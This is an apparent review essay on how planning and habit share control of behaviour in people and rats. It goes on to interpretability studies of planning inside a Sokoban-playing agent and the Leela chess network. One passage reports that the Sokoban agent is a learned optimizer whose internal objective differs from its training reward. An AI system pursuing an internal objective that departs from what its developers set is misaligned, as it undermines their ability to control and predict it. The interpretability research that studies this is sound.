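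The method works less well with outcome devaluation. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) trained two groups identically, over six sessions and 1,440 trials, then gave them different tests with between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare. One group of 28 had to learn new responses to two of four pictures. With less than half a second, they were right on 89% of trials with unchanged pictures and 64% with changed ones. With more than 1.1 seconds, they gave the old response about 28 percentage points less often.

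The other group, of 29, heard that one of two outcomes had lost its value and that they should no longer respond to the pictures leading to it. Even with less than half a second, they held back on about 83% of those trials, and on only about 22% of the trials where they should have responded. Extra time hardly changed how often they held back. So outcome value already controlled most of their responses at a speed where the first group often slipped. They may have turned the instruction into a simple rule, "ignore these two buildings", before the test began, which left little to work out during it. Their remaining mistakes may be due more to memory than to habit, because their knowledge of which picture led to which outcome had fallen from 93% to 79% over the training, and those who knew less tended to slip more.

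A person who gives an old response after 300 milliseconds may not have worked out the new one yet. In that case, the habit controls the action because no other response is ready, not because it has overridden a plan. Time limits can also shorten planning without eliminating it. *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal-directed spectrum* reports a task with three successive stages, in which people planned fewer steps ahead when they had less time to decide.

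### Intentions and what people do

Outside the laboratory, people often don't do what they intended, even when they have all the time they need. Most studies of this *intention-behaviour gap* compare what people say they intend with what they later do, which can't show that the intention caused the action. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2006) pooled experiments that had changed people's intentions and then measured whether their behaviour changed too, which is close to the test of governing set out at the start. Behaviour changed, but much less than intentions had, and intentions had less effect in circumstances that favour habits.

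So intentions partly govern what people do. Habit does not explain all of the gap between intentions and behaviour, since people also forget, change their minds or lack the opportunity. The pooled experiments also do not isolate the effect of intention, because a programme that persuades people to exercise may affect their behaviour in other ways.

Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) studied how habits and goals interact by reanalysing data on action slips, in which people do the usual thing when they meant to do something else. They found that habitual responses become active whatever the person's goal is, but that people can also use them to pursue a goal. On this account, the driver's habit of turning left is triggered every evening, but nobody notices it before the move, when it helps. Wood and colleagues object to the assumption that behaviour must be either wholly goal-directed or wholly indifferent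 to goals. They also object to the claim that every action serves some goal, because it can't be refuted.

### Right answers before deliberation

If intuition answers first and deliberation corrects it, people who get a puzzle right should usually have begun with the wrong answer. Bago and De Neys (2017) tested this in *Fast logic?* by asking people for two answers to each problem. People gave the first answer immediately, and some of the four experiments added a tight deadline or a memory load to prevent deliberation. They then had unlimited time to give a final answer.

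The argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises, since the same reasoning would prove that cows are flowers. People who judge it by belief rather than logic accept it. Bago and De Neys found that on problems like this, where logic or probability conflicts with a tempting answer, people's first answers were frequently correct, and that people gave these correct answers quickly and with high confidence. They conclude that people have logical intuitions too, and that how well a person reasons depends largely on the relative strength of competing intuitions.

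Thompson and colleagues (2018) cite experiments in which people gave answers consistent with logic and probability even under a very tight deadline. Shubert, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) note that extra time can make people more likely to judge by belief. In *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, De Neys reviews several fields and finds no solid basis for assuming that people can reach some answers only by deliberating.

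A correct and well-reasoned answer is weak evidence that deliberation produced it, because a person may reach the answer by intuition and use the extra time to find reasons for it. The same possibility arises with the written reasoning of language models. The two-response method helps by recording a person's answer before and after they have extra time to think. If the answers differ, something during that time changed the answer, but if they agree, deliberation may have checked the answer or done nothing. The method can still miss quick deliberation that finishes before the deadline for the first answer.

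### What practice does to planning

The rat experiments suggest that practice moves control from planning to habit, and some expert behaviour seems to fit this pattern. According to Drummond and Niv, chess experts report that they rarely plan many steps ahead in the middle of a game. They rely on knowledge of which positions tend to be good, such as those that control the centre, and work through possible sequences of moves only near the end.

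In a 2023 study by Bas van Opheusden and colleagues, people played a larger version of tic-tac-toe in which they needed four in a row. The researchers fitted the players' moves with a model that searches ahead and scores the positions it reaches by a few simple features. Stronger players' moves fitted a deeper search, which contradicts the simple idea that expertise replaces planning. The depth is estimated from the moves, since nobody can observe the search itself.

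The two observations are compatible. An expert may look only a few moves ahead in mid-game and still look further than a beginner. Intuition about positions may also make planning easier, because a player who can judge a position at a glance doesn't have to follow it to the end of the game. The task probably explains the difference from the overtrained rat. A rat at a single lever meets the same situation hundreds of times, so a stored response is enough. Board games keep producing new positions, so a player can't rely on stored moves alone.

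People also adapt how they plan to the problem. Callaway and colleagues (2022) tracked people's mouse movements to see which possibilities they examined, and compared the results with a model that makes the best use of limited thinking. People's planning was broadly consistent with this model, and no single rule of thumb matched it as a whole, although it departed from the optimum in systematic ways.

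### The conditions for deliberate control

Deliberation governs an action only if it finishes, or has already prepared a response, before the person has to act. This condition has the best support of all, because the experimenters varied the available time from trial to trial and other teams found the same effect. The time needed varies. *Reward accelerates the preparation of goal-directed actions* (2021) reports two experiments in which people had to respond at a set moment while a habitual response competed with the correct one. The prospect of reward shortened preparation of the correct response. The stakes also have to be high enough. For example, players planned more on trials where points counted five times and planning improved their scores.

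In an unfamiliar task, people also need free working memory to plan. The memory-load experiments support this well, and the magnetic stimulation experiments support it somewhat less. The need weakens or disappears after a few days of practice, so free working memory can't be essential to planning.

Deliberation also requires knowledge of the task, which extra time cannot replace. Volunteers in Rafei and colleagues' study slipped more when they had forgotten which picture led to which outcome, although the evidence is a modest correlation in a small group. The strong board-game players knew their game well, and looking ahead kept helping them.

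Even a person who has time, attention and knowledge may meet a situation that triggers a different response from the one they intend. Webb and Sheeran's pooled experiments indicate that habits then weaken the effect of intentions on behaviour but don't eliminate it. Nobody has measured well how much of the remaining gap between intention and behaviour is due to habits, and how much to forgetting or second thoughts.

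## Indirect control: how planners and habits shape each other

Experiments on arbitration usually take one choice at a time and estimate whether planning or habit produced it. Adding up these estimates can understate the influence of planning on a longer series of actions. A driver who decides to take the ring road then steers, brakes and changes lanes hundreds of times out of habit. Nearly all of the driver's choices are habitual, but the plan determined which road the car was on. Planning can also change what a person later does by habit, and a habit can determine what the planner tries to achieve.

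### Plans that launch routines

William James thought that people deliberate only occasionally, mainly to choose and start habitual actions, according to *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control*. In 2012 Dezfouli and Balleine developed a similar idea into a theory in *Habits, action sequences and reinforcement learning*. They proposed that habits are *action sequences*, which an animal runs through without checking the result of each step. The planner treats a whole sequence as one option. For example, a person who decides to eat at the restaurant across the road starts a routine of walking to the crossing, looking left and crossing, and plans again when the menu arrives. In the theories of arbitration, by contrast, planning and habit compete to control each step.

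A sequence forms when the reward gained from the time it saves is greater than the reward lost to the mistakes it causes. Suppose pressing a lever turns on a light or a tone, equally often. After the light, going to the magazine is the rat's best action. After the tone, going there earns one drop of juice, while another action earns two. A rat that always goes straight to the magazine loses one drop on half the trials, or 0.5 on average. If skipping the decision saves a second, and the rat has been earning 0.2 drops per second, the sequence gains 0.2 drops and loses 0.5, so the rat should keep deciding step by step. If the mistake lost only 0.2 of a drop, the average loss would be 0.1 and the sequence would be worth forming. The rat doesn't evaluate the individual steps while a sequence runs, so its estimate of the loss stops changing, and a poor sequence can last a long time.

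In *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, Dezfouli and Balleine (2013) looked for such sequences in 15 people, who each played 270 trials of a modified two-step task. Two slot machines replaced the coloured screens. The symbols in the original task moved from side to side, but here players chose between the same two keys at both steps, so they could learn "left, then right" as a unit.

Such a unit can produce behaviour that the standard analysis counts as model-free. Suppose a player presses left, reaches the machine that left rarely leads to, presses right and wins. A planner that evaluates "left, then right" as a whole learns only that the sequence won, and becomes more likely to press left again. The first press therefore looks the same whether it comes from a sequence or a stored value, but the second press can reveal the difference. Dezfouli and Balleine looked at trials where players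 reached a different machine from the one on the previous trial, so the key that had just won was no guide to the right one. Players who had just won and repeated their first press tended to repeat the second as well, and did so faster than when they switched. Players who changed their first press showed no such tendency, so the repetition was not simply a preference for one key. Models with sequences also fitted the choices better than models with stored values, though the sample was small, at 15 people.

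The theory offers another explanation of the overtrained rat's behavior. A rat that presses, checks the magazine, eats and presses again may join "check the magazine" and "press" into one unit, with the food in the middle. The planner evaluates only the whole unit, so making the food worthless away from the lever doesn't lower the unit's value. With two levers, the rat doesn't always press the same lever after checking the magazine, so no unit forms and the rat stays sensitive to devaluation.

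*Habits as action sequences* (Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine, 2014) tested a prediction, shared by the theory and Keramati and colleagues' account, that a rat should go back to deciding step by step when food stops arriving. The team trained 20 rats to press a lever until each had earned about 450 rewards of sugar solution, gave half of them an aversion to it, and then let all of them press the lever for ten minutes without any sugar. The two groups pressed equally often in the first five minutes, but the rats with the aversion pressed less in the last five. Both theories fit this result, and the rats may also have learned from the lack of sugar that the situation had changed, so the result isn't specific evidence for action sequences.

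Sequences don't explain everything that researchers attribute to stored values. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, showed in simulations that sequences imitate model-free learning only if a player records each outcome as "money" or "no money". They then had 96 people play for anywhere from minus five to plus five points and showed them which machine and key had produced each result. A planner with this information would see a rare win on one machine as a reason to switch the first press. Players still tended to repeat a first press that had paid well. They also repeated second presses and responded faster, which are the two signs of sequences. Both mechanisms therefore seem to operate in the same people, although Feher da Silva and Hare's work suggests that some apparently model-free choices may come from planners who misunderstood the task.

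While a routine is running, the planner may have little influence over it. Dezfouli and Balleine describe a monkey that had learned to push three lit buttons in a fixed order. When the experimenters moved the third light, the monkey at first still pushed the old button. People make similar mistakes, such as taking off their socks when they meant to take off only their shoes. The planner can sometimes interrupt a sequence, so Dezfouli and colleagues see the two systems as cooperating when the planner starts a habit and competing when it tries to stop one. Routines also help when they fit the goal. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* reports that a learned sequence made people faster and more accurate, and that the gain in speed depended on whether the sequence matched the response they needed.

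### Plans that train habits

A planner can also influence choices it takes no part in. In 1990 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed a design called Dyna, which makes every choice using stored values. Between choices, a planner uses its model to simulate actions and their results, and Dyna updates the stored values from this simulated experience as if it were real. Chess programs that train a network on the results of their own search work similarly.

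Gershman, Markman and Otto, in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*, designed a game to look for this process in people. On a black screen, players chose between pictures A and B. A led to a green screen and B to a blue one. The game had four phases:

1. Players made 20 choices on the black screen and learned where each picture led, without earning anything.
2. They made 20 more choices there for money. A paid 2 cents and B paid 1 cent, and the game did not continue to the next screen.
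3. They started directly on the green or the blue screen. The best picture on green paid 2 cents, and the best on blue paid 25.
4. They returned to the black screen for ten choices, without seeing what they earned.

A model-free learner would still choose A in the last phase, because it had never gone from B to the 25 cents in one sequence. A planner that understood the last phase would also choose A, because only the first picture counted towards payment. But a learner like Sutton's would switch to B. Suppose the stored value of B is 1 and the learning rate is 0.5. If the learner imagines choosing B during the third phase, it adds the 1 cent to the 25 cents available on the blue screen, for a target of 26. One imagined choice raises the stored value of B to 13.5, and a second raises it to 19.75. The target for A is only 4.

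The switch appeared, and its size depended on how much opportunity players had to think before the last phase. Some groups had to count high-pitched tones while they learned the payouts on the green and blue screens.

| During the third phase and after it | Chose B in the second phase | Chose B in the last phase |
|---|---|---|
| No tones to count | 12% | 56% |
| Counted tones | 11% | 41% |
| Counted tones, no rest (separate experiment) | 12% | 40% |
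| Counted tones, then three minutes of rest | 11% | 54% |

The resting players only sat and listened to piano music, so they saw no new payouts. In another experiment, giving players 50 choices instead of 30 in the third phase also offset the effect of the tones. Dyna predicts this, because more time allows more imagined experience.

Players might instead have planned during the last phase, wrongly believing that the second screen still counted. To test this, Gershman and colleagues had some players count tones during that phase. The tones made no detectable difference among 40 people, or among another 92 who had clearer instructions. The data were more likely if the tones had no effect than if they had one, by a factor of about four in the first group and five in the second. But the calculation involved only two steps and fixed routes, and Economides and colleagues found that practised players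 can plan under a memory load, so people may have planned at the last moment without much effort. Gershman and colleagues don't regard their results as decisive evidence for Dyna. The benefit of rest is the strongest evidence for it, though a rest might also have helped players to recall the payouts.

Rats may have a mechanism for such training. Some neurons in the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory, are active when the rat is in a particular place. Kool and colleagues note that during rest and sleep, these neurons replay sequences of activity that occurred as the rat moved around. This replay makes offline training plausible, but doesn't show that stored values change as a result.

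If habits do learn in this way, silencing the planner at the moment of choice would leave the choice unchanged even though the planner had caused it. To see the planner's influence, an experimenter would have to change its model before the rest period. The influence would also lag behind events. If the 25 cents disappeared overnight and the planner learned of it, the player would still choose B until further imagined experience had lowered B's stored value.

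### Habits that choose the goal

A planner needs a goal, and people have too many possible goals to evaluate each one in advance. Kool and colleagues illustrate a shortcut with a journalist who has a familiar series of goals each working day, such as finding out what has happened, consulting the editor and getting interviews. Because getting interviews was worthwhile yesterday, the journalist can pursue that goal today without reconsidering its value. The journalist still has to plan how to get each interview, because reaching a president differs from reaching a dissident.

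In *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (2015), Cushman and Morris tested whether people choose goals by stored value. As Kool and colleagues describe the design, players chose on each trial between two actions from a set of four. Actions 1 and 3 usually led to a blue screen, and the other two to a red one. All four actions had the same small chance of leading to a green screen instead.

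Suppose a player chooses action 1, which suggests the player wants to reach blue, but lands on green and wins. Green is equally likely after every action, so a planner has no reason to change its preferences. A learner that stores a value for each action would credit action 1 but not action 3. Yet across several experiments, such a win affected how often people later chose action 3. The simplest explanation is that the win raised the stored value of the goal "reach the blue screen", and players then used their knowledge of the task to choose an action that led there. A planner who wrongly believed that 1 and 3 shared some other advantage could behave the same way, so this explanation depends on players having understood the rules.

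Stored values can also replace the later steps of a plan. Kool and colleagues describe a three-stage experiment in which people making their first choice considered how the first stage led to the second, but relied on stored values for the third. They seem to have planned part of the way and used habit to estimate the rest. Suppose a driver compares two routes as far as a bridge and a tunnel, then relies on a general sense of how well things go from each. If a few bad evenings lower the tunnel's stored value, the driver will plan a different route, even though the search works exactly as before.

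Habit may also affect which options people consider. Kool and colleagues suggest, as a question for research, that actions with high stored values are more likely to enter the small set that a person then evaluates carefully. If so, a planner could compare the options in that set perfectly and still never consider the best action.

### Searches that stop at a loss

Reflexes can also distort planning by affecting pruning, the choice of which branches a search leaves unexplored. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) gave people a task that required evaluating sequences of choices with gains and losses along the way. People stopped evaluating a sequence as soon as they met a large loss, even when stopping was badly counterproductive because it could make them miss a larger gain beyond the loss.

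Huys and colleagues call this pruning Pavlovian because the loss triggers it as a reflex, whether or not it helps. Suppose one path loses 70 points and then gains 200, for a total of 130, while another gains 20 twice, for a total of 40. A planner that stops evaluating the first path at the loss never counts the 200, so it takes the second path. Ordinary loss aversion, which gives losses more weight than gains, would not have this effect here. Even if the loss counted double, the first path would be worth 60, still more than the second. Huys and colleagues found that people pruned more than loss aversion could explain.

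In this case the planner controls the action, since the person would act differently if the planner preferred the first path. But the reflex determines which path the planner prefers. An experimenter who looked only at the step from plan to action would conclude that the planner was in full control and miss the reflex's influence.

### Share of choices and control over outcomes

Because of these mechanisms, the share of a person's choices that are planned can give the wrong impression of what controls their day. Two hypothetical people who each take 1,000 actions illustrate this. A delivery driver plans ten times, each time choosing which customer to visit next. Each choice launches a routine of a hundred steps, such as driving a familiar route and unloading the van, so the planner makes 1% of the choices. A journalist selects ten goals by habit, such as getting an interview with a minister,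 and plans the other 990 actions, including whom to call, what to ask and how to get there. In this case, the planner makes 99% of the choices.

Reversing one of the driver's planned choices would change about a hundred actions and send the van to a different customer. Reversing one of the journalist's might just replace a train journey with a taxi ride to the same interview. Changing the purpose of the journalist's next 99 choices would require changing the goal that habit selects. So the planner has more control than habit over what the driver achieves, but less over what the journalist achieves.

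The journalist's planner still controls other outcomes. It might get the interview by asking politely or by deceiving the minister's staff, and that choice could matter more than the interview. The driver's planner does not control everything, because a routine that ignores a child in the road can cause an accident the planner never chose. A claim that "the planner governs" therefore has to specify an outcome and a period. The planner governs an outcome over a period if changing the planner's preferences at some point in that period, while leaving the other processes as they are, would change the outcome. Under this definition, a planner can govern a later choice by training habits during rest, even if it takes no part in the choice itself. A planner can also govern the means while a habit governs the end.

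An observer could tell the driver from the journalist by making the goal worthless while leaving every means of reaching it intact. Suppose the driver hears between deliveries that the next customer has cancelled, and the journalist hears that the newspaper no longer prints interviews. At the next decision, the driver's planner should choose another customer. If habit selects the journalist's goals, the journalist should keep arranging interviews as skillfully as before. This is outcome devaluation applied to the choice of a goal instead of a single lever press. As with the rats, the test has to come before the journalist has experienced a wasted interview.

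Blocking the means would give a misleading answer. If a road closed halfway through a delivery, the driver might follow the routine up to the barrier, while a journalist whose train wasn't running would find another way at once. This evidence alone would make the journalist look like the one whose life a planner governs. Timing also matters. If the cancellation came in the middle of a delivery, the driver might finish the routine and look just as insensitive as the journalist, so the observer has to wait for the driver's next choice.

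## Planning inside game-playing networks: one planner that governs and one that is overridden

Psychologists can't edit the route a driver has planned, so they cancel a delivery and watch what the driver does next. Researchers can edit a neural network's plan directly, and several teams have done so with networks that play games. In a network that plays the puzzle Sokoban, the moves largely follow the plan. In a network that plays chess, researchers have identified thousands of positions where it finds the winning move partway through its calculation but then plays a safer one.

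### A box-pushing agent that follows its plan

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and the level is lost. Bush and colleagues studied an agent that learned an 8-by-8 version with four boxes through 250 million moves of model-free reinforcement learning. The agent had no built-in search procedure. Its network has a memory laid out like the board, with three layers that each keep 32 numbers for every square. The network updates all three layers three times before each move.

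For every square, the team looked for the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. They trained linear probes, which only weigh and add their inputs, to answer up, down, left, right or never from the 32 numbers in the agent's memory for that square. Such a probe has 160 adjustable numbers, too few to solve a level by itself. It did far better than a probe that received the picture of the board instead of the agent's memory.

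Shown as arrows over the whole board, the decoded answers mostly trace connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaces a short route that turns out to be blocked with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five moves, the decoded plans became more accurate as the network kept updating. During training, the plans became readable around when the agent began to solve more levels if given this extra time.

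To test whether the plan governs the agent's moves, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route to the same goal. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. Training a probe produces a pattern of 32 numbers for each answer the probe can give. At every move, the researchers added the pattern for "never" to the agent's memory at squares on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the pattern for the direction it led in. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each type, with patterns from random, untrained probes for comparison.

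| Layer changed | Agent walks the long route | Same, random pattern | Agent pushes the box the long way | Same, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| Second | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| Third | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The results are strong for the agent's path, but the margin is smaller for boxes, especially in the first layer. The effects of the random patterns also varied widely, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points for the agent's path, so some of them diverted the agent fairly often.

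Part of this might be a simple reaction. If the pattern for "never" just makes a square unattractive, an agent without a plan might also avoid the short route. But in the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the probes then decode a new plan along the long route, although the researchers had marked only its beginning.

### How the Sokoban plan works

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analyzed a network of the same design and found a simpler description of the plan. Each layer holds 32 numbers for every square, and a *channel* is one of those numbers taken across all the squares. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold routes. One channel, for example, has high values on the squares from which a box will go right.

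The network builds a route by starting short pieces next to boxes and targets, then extending each piece by a square or so at a time. The extensions run mostly in a straight line because the connections for turning are weaker. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values that travel back along the route and erase it, so another can replace it. If two routes would move the same box in different directions, the channels for those directions suppress each other until only the stronger route remains. When the team cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. Another small group of channels reads the next move from the routes and passes it to the output.

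The researchers then tested whether the network depends on these channels. Wiping the stored memory of the 59 route channels at each step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, and wiping 37 randomly chosen route channels cut it by 41.3%. The researchers also tried to change the agent's next move by altering the channels directly. Altering the box channels worked in 86% of cases, compared with 83% when they altered the same information through probes. For the agent's own movement, the figures were 53% and 21%. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the earlier probes had also picked up channels that merely correlate with the plan, which may partly explain why Bush and colleagues' interventions sometimes failed. The mechanism also appeared in four other networks that the team trained separately.

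Taufeeque and colleagues call the agent a mesa-optimizer, or learned optimizer. The strength of a route in the channels works roughly like a value, but it doesn't match the reward used in training. As they explain in a talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the agent earns 10 points for solving a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and loses 0.1 for every step. The channels don't represent the penalty for steps. The agent picks shorter routes because they connect a box with a target sooner. The researchers used this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. The mismatch is harmless in Sokoban, but it is a real example of a network whose internal objective differs from the one its programmers set.

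The plan controls this agent's moves, since changing the plan changes them. But nobody has tested what the agent does when a simple rule favours one move and the plan another. In the levels with two routes, both routes solved the puzzle, and the rewritten plan had to overcome only the agent's original plan. Some of the 37 other channels seem to hold information for choosing moves by simple rules, but Sokoban probably gives such rules little chance to become strong, since one careless push can lose the level. In chess, by contrast, a player with good general habits can choose a reasonable move in most positions without calculating.

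### How search trains a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess program built around a neural network. Given a position, the network produces a probability for every legal move, called its policy, and an estimate of the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. A separate program then uses both in a search. It follows promising moves into future positions, asks the network to evaluate each new position, and averages the results back along the path. At each position, it next explores the move with the highest score

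Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average result the search has found so far below that move, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. P is the network's probability for the move, n is how often the search has visited it, N is the number of visits to all the moves together, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose the search has made 100 visits, 90 to a quiet move with P = 0.6 and Q = 0.1, and 10 to a sacrifice with P = 0.05 and Q = 0.7. With c at 1.5, the quiet move scores 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.6 × 10/91 ≈ 0.20. The sacrifice scores 0.7 + 1.5 × 0.05 × 10/11 ≈ 0.77, so the next visit goes to the sacrifice. Its low probability made the search slower to find it, but good results can outweigh a low probability.

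Leela trains by playing against itself, using this search to choose the moves. Training then adjusts the network so that its policy matches the share of visits each move received. If the sacrifice received 900 of 1,000 visits, its target is 90%. Training also adjusts the network's estimate of the result to match how the game ended. The version discussed here learned from the search results of an earlier Leela network, but in both cases a planner trains a fast response, as in Sutton's Dyna.

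### Looking ahead in a single pass

The network can also play alone, choosing the move with the highest probability after a single pass through its 15 layers. It might do this entirely by matching patterns, such as favoring knight moves that attack two pieces. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether it also looks ahead to future moves. They used puzzles with one winning move, and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker Leela network did not.

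In one of the puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then checkmates on h4. The network keeps a separate set of signals for each of the 64 squares. If it looks ahead, the signals for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though nothing will happen on h4 for another two moves. Jenner and colleagues tested this with an activation intervention. They changed a small detail of the position, such as the placement of one piece, so that the winning move no longer worked. They then copied the signals for a single square from the changed position into the network's calculation for the original one.

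About two thirds of the way through the network, copying the signals for the square of the third move, counting both players' moves, had an effect equivalent to the probability of the right move falling from 50% to 13%. The most sensitive unrelated square had less than a third of that effect on the researchers' scale. They also found an *attention head*, a component that passes information between squares, which often carries information from the square of the third move back to that of the first. In over a tenth of the puzzles, cutting this one link had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18% or lower. A simple probe could read the third move from the network's signals with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained network.

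This is good evidence of look-ahead, but it doesn't show a complete planner. Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, and the seventh seemed to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead. In puzzles with two good lines, disturbing the squares of one often made the network switch to the other, which suggests that it compares lines to some extent. The results varied greatly with the type of position, such as whether the opponent recaptures on the same square.

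Even so, look-ahead may explain little of how well the network plays. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that deliberate calculation can't account for a substantial part of its skill at puzzles. One reply, apparently from a member of Jenner's team, granted that look-ahead might contribute only a small part of Leela's strength, since the experiments covered a narrow set of puzzles, but disagreed that the evidence rules out a larger role. Both sides could therefore accept that look-ahead is one influence among many in Leela, which makes the network a good place to look for conflicts between look-ahead and the other influences.

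### Solutions that the network finds and drops

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, looked for such conflicts by reading a move from the middle of the network. They first posted the paper in August 2025 as *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* and revised it in 2026. Each layer of the network adds its results to a running signal, which the last step turns into move probabilities. The researchers switched off the contributions of all layers after a chosen one, so the last step produced probabilities from the signal at that point.

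In the knight puzzle, the top move in the reading after the first layer is a queen check. For several layers after that, a rook move that attacks the black queen leads, with a probability of up to 69%. The knight sacrifice takes the lead only after the tenth layer. It rises to 53%, slips to 33% after the fourteenth, and finishes at 71%. The network's preferred move therefore changes between layers, rather than one move simply gaining probability.

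The network chose the sacrifice in that puzzle, but in others the correct move ranks first in the middle layers and not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. Using nearly the same filter as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solves. They also required the network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves after the correct first move, so that it could follow the winning line if it started it.

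The solution involves a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and its first move is usually a check, a capture or both. In 68% of the puzzles, the network plays a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the solutions end in checkmate, and about half of those take the winning player only two moves.

The look-ahead still works in these positions. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments and found the same pattern with somewhat smaller effects. The square of the third move was again unusually important, and a probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Their test found look-ahead in 86% of the forgotten puzzles on which they could run it.

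It is harder to show that look-ahead found the correct move, because a pattern such as "checks are good" could also have put that move in the lead. The researchers took 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the correct move led after the fourteenth layer, and cut the link that carries information back from the third move. The correct move lost its lead in 30% of them, and in 44% when they also cut a second look-ahead link. When they instead cut the strongest other link in the same attention head, it lost its lead in only 6%. The 30% and 44% are lower bounds, because information about future moves can also travel by other paths, so it is still unclear how many of the 8,648 solutions came from look-ahead.

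### A late shift towards safety

To find out what displaces the solutions, Sandmann and colleagues measured how each layer's preferred moves would change the position. They used the scoring terms of Stockfish 8, an older chess program with handwritten rules for rating features such as king safety. For example, if a layer gives 70% to a move that reduces the opponent's threats by 40 points and 30% to one that increases them by 20, its choices reduce the threats by 22 points on average. Over 10,000 ordinary positions, the early and middle layers favoured attacking the opponent's king and making threats, while the late layers increasingly favoured protecting the network's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

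The shift might accompany the forgetting without causing it, so the team intervened on the network's signals. Using ordinary games, they calculated how the signals would have to change for the network to give more weight to the opponent's threats, then pushed them the opposite way after the fourteenth layer. They chose the strength of the push on a separate collection of 10,000 puzzles, where it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.5%, gaining 519 puzzles and losing 129. The same push recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles outside that collection. Random pushes had much less effect.

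This is causal evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the override. But with the push, the network also solved 34% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the push did more than release suppressed solutions. Puzzles often reward bold moves, so a network that gives less weight to threats might score better on them even if it calculated nothing. Sandmann and colleagues found that a bias towards checks, captures and sacrifices explains part of the effect but not all of it. A test over whole games would show how much the push weakens play in ordinary positions where caution is right.

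The figures for the two groups imply that the network forgot the solutions to about 450 of the 10,000 puzzles, or 4.5%. Some of those solutions would be lucky hits by an early layer, since a puzzle counts as forgotten if any one of the earlier readings solves it.

### What the training asked for

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the late layers favored quiet moves because training had rewarded those moves. They ran the search that had supplied the network's training targets, with its original settings, on all the forgotten puzzles. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the solution, and the solution was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. Had these positions come up in training, the target would almost always have been the winning move.

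They almost certainly never came up. The network learned a preference for safety that suits the games it trained on, and applied it where it doesn't fit. A planner trained the network's fast responses, but those responses then suppressed a solution that the same planner would have chosen. So a training method can favour the planner's answer in every training case and still produce a network that overrides that answer in other cases.

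When Leela plays as a complete program, the external search corrects most of these mistakes. The table shows how often the program plays the right first move in a forgotten puzzle, depending on how many positions it can search. The last column shows the same program using the move probabilities from the fourteenth layer, the one before the last.

| Positions searched | Normal network | Probabilities from the fourteenth layer |
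|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 44% |
| 8 | 54% | 75% |
| 32 | 78% | 86% |
| 128 | 92% | 95% |
| 800 | 98% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 99% | 99% |

The search recovers because it evaluates the position after the sacrifice, where the network detects the win. A low initial probability only makes the search take longer to reach that position. So two planners influence the full program's move, one inside the network and the search outside it. The late layers can override the inner planner, and the search can override the late layers if it has enough time.

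### When the late layers are right

The last layers improve the network's play, so they are not a fault in it. In a tournament between the readings from different layers, the rating rose only from 993 at the sixth layer to 1,117 at the twelfth, then to 1,356, 1,670 and 2,268 over the last three. The final gain of about 600 points means that the last layer would be expected to score about 97% against the one before it. The comparison somewhat favors the last layer, because the earlier layers were never trained to produce a move by themselves, but the gain is very large.

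The last layer helps on balance, even on hard puzzles. In the solved set, the fourteenth layer's leading move was wrong in 23% of puzzles, so the last layer corrected about 5,500. It spoiled about 3,800 of the forgotten puzzles, for which the fourteenth layer still had the right move. Caution also does more harm in puzzles than in ordinary games, where a sacrifice based on a miscalculation usually loses and a quiet move usually keeps the game going.

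The uncertainty rule of Daw and colleagues gives control to whichever process has the more certain estimate. In the forgotten puzzles, it seems to favour the look-ahead, because a search for a mate in two reaches a certain result after three moves, with little room for error, while the preference for safety comes from positions unlike these. On this view, the network either doesn't compare how reliable the two are or compares them badly in unfamiliar positions.

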